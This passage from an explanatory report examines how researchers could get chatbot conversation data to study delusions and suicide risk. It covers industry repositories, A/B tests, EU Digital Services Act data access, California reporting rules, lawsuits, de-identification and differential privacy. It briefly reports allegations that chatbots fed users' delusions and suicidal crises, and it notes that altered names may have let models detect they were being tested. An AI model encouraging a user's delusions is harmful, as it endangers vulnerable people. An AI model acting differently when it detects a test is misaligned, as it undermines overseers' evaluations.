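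Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They want the records to include borderline cases, in which a user's behaviour looked worrying but nobody reported harm. These cases could help researchers understand why some people recover from a worrying period and others do not.

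The repository would need a random sample of other users as controls, in addition to the borderline cases. Without them, if a company finds the borderline cases by searching for claims that the chatbot is alive, everyone in the repository will have made or received such claims, and researchers cannot learn whether the claims predict harm. The repository would also need the total number of users from which the company drew each group.

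Companies could contribute the results of their own experiments, which donated chat histories don't contain. Many online services run A/B tests, in which they randomly give users different versions of a product and compare the results. Suppose a company gave a warmer chatbot to 10 million users for six months and the usual one to another 10 million. At 1 episode per 10,000 users, the group with the usual chatbot would have about 1,000 episodes. If warmth raised the risk by 20%, the other group would have about 1,200. That difference of 200 is more than four times its standard error of about 47.

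Because users were assigned versions at random, the difference would be an effect of the chatbot, which a case-control study cannot establish. But companies would still need to learn who fell ill, and continuing the test would be unethical once they had good reason to think one version was harmful.

### Research independence

Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI and credits to use OpenAI's and Google's models. *DelusionEval* also had support from both companies, including a grant from OpenAI's mental health programme. Nothing in either paper suggests that the funding changed the results, and both criticise chatbots made by the funders. The risk of influence is greater when a company also controls the logs, because it can refuse the next request from a team whose findings it dislikes.

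Moore and colleagues want companies to commit to publishing safety results in peer-reviewed venues whatever they find. For outside studies, researchers could register their questions and methods in advance, and an outside body could decide who gets access to the data. These steps would make it harder for companies or researchers to withhold an unwelcome result.

### Whether EU law reaches private chats

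European law may soon give researchers a right to some of OpenAI's data. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online services. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

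Article 40(12) lets researchers use data that are publicly accessible on the service, so it is of little use for studying private conversations. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study "systemic risks" or to judge whether the company's measures against them are adequate. A study of delusions could plausibly qualify.

It is unclear whether the request could include chats. ChatGPT's designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Much of what people write to ChatGPT involves no web search. The EU designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service, which suggests that one part of a product can fall outside the rules. But the DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think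 there is a case for including the chat function.

Another dispute concerns the word "data", which neither the DSA nor its detailed rules on access define. According to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), platform companies tend to take the word to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets. Researchers could not use such data for a case-control study, because they would need to follow the same person across conversations.

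The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to request the data, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* For OpenAI, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, and disclose their funding. They do not have to live in the EU.

The process has been slow so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. No researcher had obtained access by then, according to an EU official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Bruns, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), reports from a conference that regulators had approved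 no applications by mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google, which conflicts with these reports unless they mean an application still under review.

*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes its own team's rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025, and the Irish regulator replied about 80 working days later. The team had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its status as vetted researchers, its independence and its data security. Two of its members had even taken part in a pilot where participants discussed how the process should work.

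According to Bruns, platform companies argue that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Companies also fear "fishing expeditions" (broad requests without a clear purpose), according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Researchers reply that they cannot specify every variable in advance when looking for risks that nobody yet understands. A case-control study would partly answer both concerns, because its question and the number of people it covers are fixed even though the warning signs are unknown.

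The DSA applies these duties only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a small companion app could be exempt even if its users were at greater risk. Researchers must also apply separately for each service's data, although a person may discuss the same delusion with several chatbots.

### State reports and lawsuits

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. Operators must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain information that identifies users.

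These counts will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 10,000 referrals may have referred 10,000 people once or 100 people 100 times each. A better detector will increase referrals even if no more users are in danger. The law also does not require operators to count delusions.

Researchers can learn much more about a few people from lawsuits. Moore and colleagues mention seven cases filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including addiction, delusions and suicide. In an earlier case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, quoted his ChatGPT messages in their complaint. OpenAI replied that the quotes were selective and gave the transcripts to the court under seal. Lawyers on both sides choose what supports their case, so public excerpts are a poor basis for estimating how a chatbot usually behaves.

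Courts can also order a company to hand over far larger samples. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The publishers' lawyers and experts can examine them for that case, but other researchers cannot. Even if they could, a sample of separate conversations would not show how one person's beliefs changed over months.

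### Why long histories identify people

Removing names from a chat history does not make it anonymous. Suppose a user mentions that she teaches in a town of 20,000 people, where 200 people are teachers. If one teacher in 40 has twins, a remark about her twins leaves five candidates, and a remark about a recent divorce may leave only her. None of these details would identify her on its own, and she may have mentioned them months apart.

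Long histories contain many such details. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 22% of turns, or about 600 turns for the average donor. They report that 12.9% of turns mention a location and 11.7% mention health, although these may be shares of only the turns that contain personal data.

The *DelusionEval* team used software to replace identifying details with invented ones. Eight team members then read the selected stretches of up to 20 messages and removed what the software had missed. The team withheld the versions with hundreds of earlier messages because it could not reliably de-identify so much text.

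Removing every identifying detail gets much harder as a chat history gets longer. If this process misses an identifying detail in 1 message out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 2% for 20 messages, 33% for 400, and 99.6% for 5,500, the average length of the histories donated to Karnam and colleagues.

De-identification can also distort the research. The replacement names in *DelusionEval* sometimes included professional titles, which looked odd in casual chats and may have helped the models detect that they were being tested. *DelusionEval* is also inconsistent about access to the short versions. It states in one place that the team does not release its evaluation data and in another that reviewed portions are available under a data use agreement.

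Other teams protect donors by limiting what happens to the data. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file with users' names and contact details, do not share the histories, and will delete them within three years of the project's end. They used GPT-4o to label the chats, so no additional company saw them. But nobody else can check the labels against the original text, and the histories may no longer exist if researchers want to relabel them with a better annotator in 2030.

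### People who never agreed to take part

A donor can consent to sharing her own chat history, but it may include private information about people who haven't consented, such as her sister's drinking. Karnam and colleagues report information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns. That is about 350 turns in the average history if the percentage is of all turns, or about 80 if it is only of turns with personal data.

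Asking everyone mentioned in the chat logs for permission would be impractical and could do harm. A researcher who contacted a donor's former husband, for example, would reveal that she had written about him. Ethics boards can instead require researchers to remove other people's names, keep the text in a secure room and avoid quoting it. These measures reduce the risk to the people mentioned but still don't let them choose whether to be included.

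Collecting chat histories puts privacy at risk even if every researcher is honest. Histories from people with psychosis would be valuable to hackers, insurers and lawyers, and someone could lose their job if theirs leaked. Researchers can reply that companies already hold the same conversations, and that more people may come to harm without independent studies. The objection and the reply are both sound, which is a reason to collect histories from only as many people as the study needs.

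### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy protects people when researchers publish totals. It adds random noise to the results so that nobody can learn much about whether a particular person was in the data. For any set of possible results S, it requires

P(result in S with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without her data)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including her data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

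For a count of people, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 / ε. That is about 1.4 at ε = 1, which hardly matters for a count of 200 patients. But the limit applies to everything researchers publish from the data. Suppose they publish 100 counts: the number of the 200 patients who displayed each of 25 features in each of four months. If they divide ε equally, each count has an ε of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 141. A feature that 60 patients displayed could easily appear as 200 or as a negative number.

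The same noise would barely affect a count of 100,000 ordinary users. More refined methods add less noise, but they still distort counts of rare events the most, because the noise does not shrink when there are fewer cases. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to a company's statistics on everyday use than to a detailed study of a few hundred patients. Consent and a secure room would preserve far more of the evidence for such a study, though donors would have to trust the people who run the room.
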